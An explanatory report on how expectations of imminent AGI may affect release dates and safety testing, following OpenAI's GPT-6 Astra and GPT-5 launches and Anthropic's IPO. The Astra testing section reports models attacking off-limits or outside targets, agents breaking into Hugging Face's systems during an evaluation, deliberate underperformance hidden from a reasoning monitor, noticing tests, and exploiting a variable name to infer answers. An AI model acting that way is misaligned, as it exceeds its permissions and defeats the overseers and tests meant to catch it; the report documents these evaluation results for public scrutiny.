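# How expectations of imminent AGI affect when AI companies release models and how long they test them

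## How a model gets released, and what people expect of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and forecasts of when it will arrive depend on the definition used. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both think it could arrive before 2030. Their companies also sell current models, and they test new models for dangerous abilities and gaps in their safeguards before releasing them. Critics worry that a company will release sooner and test less if it, its investors or its rivals believe AGI is close. The general term for this is deployment pressure, which means any incentive to release a model earlier, or to more people, than the developer would choose on technical and safety grounds alone.

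The worry is hard to assess without knowing what happens between the end of training and release, so it helps to follow one model through that period.

### From training to the public

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Most of what outsiders know about its testing comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

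OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the model runs only in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. The last stage is external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Astra also had to pass alignment tests, which check that a model stays within its instructions and permissions, before any employees could use it, and at first only some could.

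Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and testers may get an earlier one than the public does. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, tested a "near-final" version of Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received several pre-release versions, including one that OpenAI had left without the usual refusals to answer biology questions, so that SecureBio could see what the model knew. Test results from a checkpoint apply to the released model only if later training changed little.

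OpenAI compares the results of capability tests with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only the goal. In one test, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some protections, and it needed 12 more hours to break the official release. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It treats all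 such scores as lower bounds, since a better prompt or a longer run might reveal more capability.

Safeguard tests then check whether a user can get the model to use these capabilities, and whether it might use them unasked. OpenAI ran automated attackers that searched for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Four private firms also searched, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI also planted off-limits targets beside very hard hacking tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

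External evaluators got less reassuring results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built simulated hacking tasks in which an internet connection seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The institute cautioned that Astra often reasoned that the setting might be fake, which makes it hard to predict from this result how it would behave on real systems. The institute also had limited time and could not complete its tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring during long tasks. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. Because the time was short and Astra often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

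The findings then pass through several levels of the company. An internal Safeguards Report informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the protections were sufficient for a public launch. According to AiNews's report on the April 2025 version of the framework, the group consists of internal safety leaders and can recommend release, ask for stronger protections or advise delay. Outside testers have no vote, and leadership makes the final decision, which a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee.

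OpenAI published the card on launch day, so most readers first saw the evidence after the decision to release the model. It revised the card three times that month, once to correct health-benchmark scores from a misconfigured test. The launch began as a restricted release, meaning that only selected outside users got the model. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get it first, followed by paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days". That second step is a public release, meaning that the model is available to the general public or to any paying customer. OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

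The release date is set outside this sequence, by people elsewhere in the company who know when servers will be free, what customers want and what a rival is about to announce. The date affects every test because it limits the evaluation period, the time between testers' first access to a model version and the release decision. Testing starts when a checkpoint is ready, so if a near-final checkpoint is due three weeks before launch and training overruns by ten days, the testers have eleven days left unless the launch is also delayed.

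A company can also base the release date on evidence about a model's risks, as OpenAI partly did with Astra. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. By mid-August, OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might be Critical. It cited both as signs of growing risk in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed parts of the release. On 1 September, it announced that Astra would be available soon and said that a new round of attacks on the safeguards was still in progress. It launched Astra two days later.

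### Four things "rushed" can mean

Someone who calls a release rushed may mean that the company released the model earlier than it otherwise would have, or that it spent less time evaluating it. They may also mean that testers did less each day, with fewer staff, less computing power and fewer attempts at each task, or without seeing the model's reasoning. Or they may mean that the company lowered its standard and released a model on results that would once have held it back.

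Each of these can change independently, and with Astra they moved in different directions. Its release date moved later, yet Apollo said its own testing window was short. OpenAI put a lot of effort into at least one area, its automated search for jailbreaks, which used 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours by its partial count. That work would take one A100 almost 23 years but ten thousand of them only 20 hours, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much automated attack testing took place. Some tests can't be shortened this way. Astra's two browser attacks ran one after the other for a total of 41 hours, and more chips would not have produced the final result on the first evening. Laboratory studies with human volunteers take even longer. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and accepts that such studies might later lead it to change that rating.

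The bar is the hardest of the four to see. OpenAI raised it in some places by adding alignment tests before internal use and monitoring all of Astra's tool use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. But OpenAI also accepted that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI went ahead because Astra had a better record of respecting restrictions.

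Comparison over time is difficult too, because the tests change. With Astra, OpenAI retired two of its advanced biology tests and added three, whose pass marks it describes as preliminary. At least one retirement was reasonable, because some checkpoints had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name. Still, readers have no fixed scale for judging whether the biology standard changed between two models. A company can also lower its standards openly, and some safety frameworks allow this if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

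The number of days between first access and release measures only the length of the evaluation period, and a postponed launch doesn't prove that testing was thorough.

### Who expects AGI, and when

The shortest forecasts come from people who run AI companies or invest in them. In August 2026 Altman said that OpenAI might have an AGI-level system internally by the end of the year, as the Ukrainian outlet ZN.ua reported in *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*. Hassabis has shortened his estimate several times. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he estimated five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and two or three years in an interview later in 2026. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon'*. He has also acknowledged using some urgent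 language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, so his statements may not be purely forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a fund, told his clients in a letter of 28 November 2026 to expect AGI as early as 2027 or 2028, as Mint reported in *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*.

Predictions from full-time forecasters vary more. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. FutureSearch, which tracked the change, defines AGI as machines that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, and concedes that this definition only loosely fits some of the forecasts it compares. In spring 2026, Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, gave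 a median of 2039 and a range of 2028 to 2050 for superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its forecast assumed no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. AGI would presumably come sooner than superintelligence.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the longest timelines. It surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and three-in-four by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Under the survey's strict definition, an AGI system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90%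 of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Altman's internal system could exist this year without being on sale, so part of the gap between 2026 and 2050 comes from different definitions of AGI.

Part of the difference is real disagreement, and the panel's record is no reason to favour its view. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study by the same institute, which found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Something similar happened during the 2026 survey. Panelists forecast the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation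 METR posted a result of 3.1 hours.

The public expects slower progress than either group. The institute's median forecasts for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at that same reliability were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up present methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods rather than dates, and the survey is now old by the standards of the field.

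Several company heads, some investors and some forecasters expect AGI soon, but the public in general does not. The expectations of company heads and investors may be enough to affect releases, since company heads approve launches and investors fund them.

### From expectation to evaluation

Expectations of AGI may hurry releases through a chain of causes. Expecting AGI soon would bring in money and attention, and change what rivals believe about one another. These effects would lead a company to launch earlier, or keep it from delaying, and the fixed date would then limit evaluation in one of the ways described above.

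Expectations of AGI affect model releases most visibly through funding. An investor who expects AGI in 2028 will pay for a stake in a leading company, and will value it at far more than its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) would support. The company uses the capital to sign compute commitments, which are multi-year contracts to pay for chips or cloud capacity whether or not it uses them. It needs revenue to pay those bills, and a new model brings in revenue only once customers have it. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI is central to how AI firms pitch for investment, and that it carries a built-in threat that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will.

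AI researchers disagree about whether companies would release models good enough to speed up AI research itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews on such models with 25 researchers, most of them from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Financial pressure to release the models came up in ten interviews. "Holding a model back is expensive," said a startup founder, who pointed to the labs' need to raise billions every year. Participants also gave reasons not to release them. Keeping an advantage over competitors came up in twelve interviews, and the scarcity of computing power came up in ten, since chips that serve customers cannot also run experiments. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected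 public release. These are predictions from the 25 of 182 invited researchers who agreed to talk, and nobody has checked them against what companies did. They do show that expecting AGI soon can be a reason to release fewer models as well as a reason to release them faster.

OpenAI's own conduct fits both readings. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its later pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. If that is accurate, OpenAI paused despite real competitive pressure.

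Commercial competition could also explain any haste. A company that sells subscriptions wants to release its new model before a rival does, because customers switch, and it would want this even if nobody expected AGI. The founder in Field and colleagues' study described a similar pressure to show growth to backers. But the two explanations overlap, because backers may be willing to invest billions a year only because they expect AGI. Separating them would require cases where one varies and the other does not, such as companies that face the same competition but hold different beliefs about AGI, or launch dates that moved when forecasts changed and no rival had announced anything.

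## How public promises about AGI turn into launch dates

Company heads who expect AGI soon also say so in public, which has effects whether or not they are right. Investors, customers and job applicants may take Altman's forecast of an AGI-level system by the end of the year as a promise. They act on it and eventually want to see the system. Sociologists were describing this process in other industries by the 1990s. Their theory was not designed to explain dates, but it suggests how a general claim about the future could set the release date for a particular model.

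### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises about a technology turn into requirements that people then have to meet. He studied a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology (fine filters for liquids and gases) and the international race to build high-definition television. Such work grew into a field called the sociology of expectations, and Van Lente later co-wrote an editorial on it, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

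The cycle starts with a promise, usually a vague one. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) points out that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful and the work still needs investment. An attractive enough promise brings in money and staff and gives the project some protection. At AKZO, expectations of future results shaped the research agenda and helped keep the project going.

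Funders want to know what they will get for their money, so the promise has to become more specific. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how a vague picture of a possible world leads to a list of particular functions, which a funded project then sets out to deliver.

Meanwhile, other people start to plan around the promise. Engineers at membrane conferences wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian companies had got. Each took the others' interest as a sign that the technology was real and that falling behind would hurt them. One told van Lente, a university researcher writing a history of membranes, that his interest showed they must be worth taking seriously.

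By this stage the promise has become a requirement, because whoever made it has spent other people's money, and competitors and customers have made plans that assume success. Partial results then justify a new, more detailed promise, and the cycle repeats. Borup and Konrad note that the gap between promise and reality may shrink with each round, but doesn't always.

If an AI company's chief executive predicts AGI by 2028, investors and employees may commit themselves on the strength of that prediction, and the company then has to show them progress. The most visible way to do so is to release a new model, which doesn't have to be AGI but has to make AGI look closer than the last model did. Borup and Konrad contrast the long gap between promise and result in research with the much shorter gap for consumer products, where buyers soon find out what they have bought. AI companies make both kinds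 of promise because they sell subscriptions now and promise AGI later, so the public can use each product launch to check the larger promise.

That last step extends the theory. None of van Lente's cases involved a company that releases a new product every few months, and he mainly asked why engineers pursue one technology over another, not how fast they develop it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) comes closer to the question of timing in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that hype creates the illusion of a rapidly closing window of opportunity, which pushes people to act before it shuts. But his paper is theoretical and draws on public statements by AGI's promoters, so it can't show whether anyone moved a launch for this reason.

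### The hype cycle and its critics

The best-known description of how expectations rise and fall is the hype cycle, a five-phase curve that the analyst Jackie Fenn introduced at the consultancy Gartner in 1995. A breakthrough attracts attention, expectations climb to a peak, and then they fall into a trough when early products disappoint. Understanding then slowly improves until the technology reaches a plateau of productive use. Journalists often place AI on this curve, where a disappointing model launch looks like the start of the fall.

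Researchers have found little reason to trust the curve as a forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves cites critics who call it a folk theory, and others who find it inaccurate and too simple to capture what drives innovation. Borup and Konrad make a much weaker claim with their hype–disappointment cycle, which does not guarantee a plateau. In their cycle, expectations grow, collapse and lose their power to coordinate people. They may then return, in the same form or a new one, and may collapse again.

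*Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) studied advanced biomass gasification, which turns plant matter into fuel gas and has been at the forefront of work on energy from biomass since the late 1970s. The study found two cycles of hype and disappointment and one period of slower, contested development. Expectations mostly followed changes in the surrounding context and were less influenced by progress in the technology itself. If AI is similar, neither a bad reception for one model nor a burst of enthusiasm is strong evidence of whether the technology is advancing.

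Unlike gasification, AGI is also very loosely defined. Belsunces Gonçalves says that technologies with vague applications recover more easily from disappointment because their promoters can change direction or rename the goal. He calls AGI a case of "deep hype", meaning overpromising about a future so distant and undefined that almost nobody can check the promise now. The term fits statements about the transformation of civilisation but not AI companies' nearer promises, because a forecast for the end of this year will soon be right or wrong, and customers can try a named model on the day it comes out.

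### GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5 was a promise of this nearer kind, and much of its history took place in public.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A month later Sam Altman said the company was not yet training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. In spring 2024 he told students at Stanford that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, which he called the dumbest model they would ever have to use again. He gave no date, but he had now tied the name GPT-5 to a large improvement.

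The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's project, codenamed Orion, was behind schedule and that at least two long training runs had fallen short of researchers' hopes. Altman still wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In February he announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 would combine several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3, which would no longer be released separately. He expected GPT-5 within months. In April he said OpenAI would release o3 on its own after all, and GPT-5 a few months later. He explained that the company could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, that combining everything had proved harder than expected, and that it needed enough computing capacity to meet demand.

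Up to this point the promise seems to have delayed the launch. People expected a model called GPT-5 to be a big step, so when OpenAI had a model that was only a moderate step, it could either wait or give the model a smaller number, and it did both. Van Lente's theory allows for this, since a promise can create requirements for quality as well as timing. These requirements push the launch date in opposite directions, because a company that has promised a great deal may need longer to deliver it.

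Altman then became more definite about the timing, saying in June that GPT-5 would probably come out that summer. In July he told a podcast host that GPT-5 had answered a question he couldn't, and that he had felt useless compared with it. He also tried to limit expectations by warning that GPT-5 was not the experimental OpenAI system that had just reached gold-medal level on mathematical olympiad problems. On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*.

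OpenAI released GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users, including free users, on 7 August 2025. Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. He called it a significant step towards AGI but said it could not yet keep learning after release, which he considered important. An automatic router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned at length. At the same time, OpenAI removed most of its older models from ChatGPT's menu.

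GPT-5's reception was poor. A chart in the launch video showed a score of 69.1% as a shorter bar than a score of 52.8%. The router broke down for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Many users complained that its answers were short and cold, and wanted the older GPT-4o back. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

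But GPT-5 did better than o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, where OpenAI reported scores of 74.9% and 69.1% respectively. Users were disappointed partly because OpenAI had already released much of the progress since GPT-4 in o3 and other models, so regular users saw only the latest gains. They were also comparing GPT-5 with what they had heard about it over the previous two years.

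OpenAI responded within days by promising to bring back GPT-4o for paying users, raising their usage limits and letting them choose between fast and slow modes. Altman told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the rollout. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it advertised as warmer in tone, and further updates led to GPT-5.6 Sol. The next whole-number release, GPT-6 Astra, arrived almost 13 months after GPT-5, which had come nearly 29 months after GPT-4. OpenAI may have learned that smaller, more frequent releases avoid building up expectations around a single launch. Faster technical progress and stronger competition would also explain the change, and OpenAI's public statements don't show which mattered most.

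Several steps of the cycle are therefore on the public record for GPT-5, including the promises, the slipping schedule, the disappointment and the repairs. The link between the promises and the final date is an inference. No published document or insider account shows that OpenAI chose 7 August because people had waited so long, or that someone asked for another month and did not get it. The broken router and the faulty chart are consistent with a hurried launch, but such mistakes also happen in unhurried launches. They were also faults in the product and its presentation, so they are not evidence of how well OpenAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

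### The dispute over whether Astra is AGI

The boldest claims about GPT-5 came before its launch, and Altman himself said the model fell short of AGI. But at the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He presented this as a personal belief and left users to judge for themselves (Diario TI, *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*). OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

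Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and announced that AGI was here. In the same post he said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would soon be running. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered no definition of AGI and no further evidence. He also has an obvious commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the processors.

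OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Astra's results on work-like tests are mixed by that standard. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which asks a model to automate a workflow of several steps. Neither score shows directly how Astra compares with people across most jobs, but it is hard to describe a model as outperforming humans at most valuable work when it fails more than half of such workflows.

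Much of the argument concerned a different test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, which discards that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. With its reasoning kept, it also used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of the levels. Both scores are genuine. The higher one shows what Astra can do with a suitable memory, while the lower one is better for comparing it with rivals. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, revised five of its metrics after the launch. The foundation also said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI,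 because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules.

Marcus took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive and felt vindicated by its use of symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had promoted for years. But he expected it to fail often on open-ended tasks in the real world. After Huang's post, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The criteria are only the two men's proposal, but they give readers something to check, which Brockman and Huang had not provided.

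Brockman's version is especially hard to check because he was predicting how people will see Astra in a couple of years, and nobody can show before then that he was wrong. In this respect, it is closer to Belsunces Gonçalves's deep hype than the promises about GPT-5 were.

After a claim like this, customers will expect Astra's successor to do more than score a few points higher on the same tests. The AI Now Institute calls AGI an "ever-shifting goalpost", and a company that claims to have reached it needs a new goal to keep investors interested, most obviously superintelligence. That would add to the pressure for another impressive launch. Claiming the milestone could also reduce the pressure, since the company no longer has to hurry to be first. Nobody has measured either effect. OpenAI's next decision suggests that promises don't always force releases. According to Live Science, the company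 abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, only weeks after Brockman had welcomed the AGI era.

### Does talk of AGI shield companies from scrutiny?

The sociology of expectations treats promises as a normal part of developing technology. The AI Now Institute is more critical, and charges that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that if AGI will solve humanity's hardest problems, almost any present drawback looks small by comparison. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centres because AGI offers the best chance of a solution.

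Claims about AGI are hard to dispute because the term is vague. Its meaning ranges from Dario Amodei's "geniuses in a data center" to the definition reportedly used in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a system that can generate $100 billion in profits. Promoters can also set aside the faults of current models by saying that AGI will be a wholly new kind of system without those faults. AI Now argues that such claims give governments an excuse to wait and give technical experts authority over fields such as nursing and education, where other people know more. AI Now's executive director, Amba Kak, has also warned that the "hysteria and hype" around ever faster rollouts could undo progress on responsible release practices.

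AI Now offers examples of this reasoning, but it doesn't show that a company tested a model less because talk of AGI had protected it from criticism. The Astra launch also complicates the argument, because Brockman's claim attracted scrutiny. Within days, journalists were explaining the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores and critics were asking for definitions. AI Now could reply that this scrutiny was misdirected, since arguing about whether Astra deserves a label can draw attention away from whether its testers had enough time. That seems plausible, but showing it would require comparing how much attention each question received.

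Company leaders can also answer that they mean what they say. OpenAI wrote in its founding announcement in December 2015, when it had no product to sell, that human-level AI could bring immense benefit or immense damage. The statement was still useful to its founders, who needed donors and researchers, but they can't have invented it to market ChatGPT. Talking openly about AGI can also hurt executives. Altman's talk before GPT-5 made an ordinary improvement look like a failure, and Brockman risked ridicule by making a claim that OpenAI left out of its launch materials. But leaving the claim out could also suggest that it was marketing, since an executive can win headlines with it and the company never has to defend it in writing.

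A statement can be both sincere and useful, as Hassabis's admission about his urgent language suggests. Investors and customers form the same expectations whether or not the speaker is sincere. Sincerity matters more when the company decides on a release. A leader who privately doubts that AGI is near has mainly commercial reasons to hurry. A leader who believes it is near may fear that a rival will get there first, but also has a reason to slow down, since such a powerful system could do serious harm if released before it is safe.

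## How investors and stock listings affect release timing

AI company leaders who would prefer to wait still have to pay for the computers they have ordered, and much of that money comes from investors. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to estimate the amounts from leaks and announcements. Then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival, had to publish its accounts as it prepared for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also released a new model during those preparations, so its case can help show whether investors' expectations affect launch dates.

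### From valuation to launch date

Investors in AI companies mostly pay for profits that don't exist yet. In late November 2026, the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, around 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Wang, Hu and Vinn (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, that the company projects revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. The November valuation was less than eight times that projected revenue.

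It is unclear how much of that price depends on AGI. Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 were 14 times those of a year earlier, and a buyer with no opinion about AGI could justify the price by assuming a few more years of growth at a much slower rate. But the company ties its future to far more capable models. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the prospectus and describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Investors who accept that plan are in effect betting on something close to AGI.

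The company spends the capital on compute, which it has to commit to early. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). For example, a company might order servers in mid-2026 for late 2027, assuming that a new model will bring in customers that September. If the planned release slips to December, the company still has to pay for the servers on schedule. It can cover the three months of missing income from its savings, borrow, cut other spending or try to launch on time after all. A company with more debt and less savings has a stronger reason to keep the original date.

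However, Anthropic can still use the new servers if a model is late. It treats its computing power as one shared pool for training, research and customers, so it can run older models on the servers or do more research. A delay costs the company the extra income from the new model, which is less than the full cost of the servers.

### What Anthropic's prospectus contains

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, on 26 October. A company files an S-1 before first selling shares to the public in the United States.

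Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that an updated filing in November showed revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $17 billion for the third quarter.

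Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from just over $400 billion to just over $800 billion, depending on what they include. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives at least $417 billion since late 2025 for renting chips and servers, which Anthropic owes however its business performs. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, counted around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it impossible to cancel, with the largest shares going to Google ($111 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). A New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reaches $807 billion by including agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. The lower figures better measure the pressure on Anthropic, because it can't get out of most of those payments.

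At the sales pace of the first half of 2026, the $417 billion in commitments equals nearly 13 years of revenue. Sales roughly doubled in the third quarter, which cut that to about six years. Whether the commitments look manageable or alarming depends on whether such growth continues. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, well above the third-quarter sales pace of about $68 billion a year.

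That growth has come with a rapid succession of new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers usually move to the newest model, so a company that replaced its whole range twice a year would report a similar share even if no customer ever considered leaving. Many customers would have kept paying for the old model if there hadn't been a new one, so the figure doesn't show how much revenue a company would lose by releasing nothing for six months.

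Competition between models gives a better idea of what a late or weak model costs a company. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. Wang and colleagues reported that in September, users of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably react faster than most. Some investors told Reuters that large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve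 months, while switching costs last longer.

Launching a new model on time does not guarantee that a company will meet its revenue target. OpenAI had a new model on sale at the end of November, but its revenue run rate was about $50 billion, hardly more than two months earlier and almost 20% below its own target for the quarter. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, reports that the Wall Street Journal blamed a muted reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. If that account is right, customers pay for a noticeable improvement, and a company may earn more by taking longer to deliver one. But the company could spend the extra weeks entirely on improving the product and give its safety testers no more time than before.

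AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to release often. Older models lose their value quickly. Prices for AI text processing have fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data that Yeni Şafak cites, and models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Newer models can also be more efficient, which lets a company serve more customers with the same chips. This matters to Anthropic, which told investors that demand for Claude exceeds its computing capacity.

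According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic told investors that its safety precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't limit themselves in the same way. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also acknowledged that new models might develop so quickly that it would lack time to evaluate and safeguard them. This second risk comes from using AI to build AI, and it would exist even at a company without investors.

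Such passages are weaker evidence than they look. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose many risks before listing, and a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue if it occurs. The warnings show that Anthropic's leaders recognise a trade-off between safety and speed, but not which one the company has chosen in any particular case. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

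Ordinary shareholders also can't vote Anthropic's founders out. One special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board. Any stock market pressure therefore has to work indirectly, through the value of employees' shares or the price at which the company can raise more money.

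### Anthropic's listing

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models. Customers had complained that the originals refused too many legitimate requests, and Anthropic said its safeguards would now step in 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasted this commercially friendly tone with OpenAI's warnings about Astra on the same day. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the safeguards protect less or make fewer mistakes.

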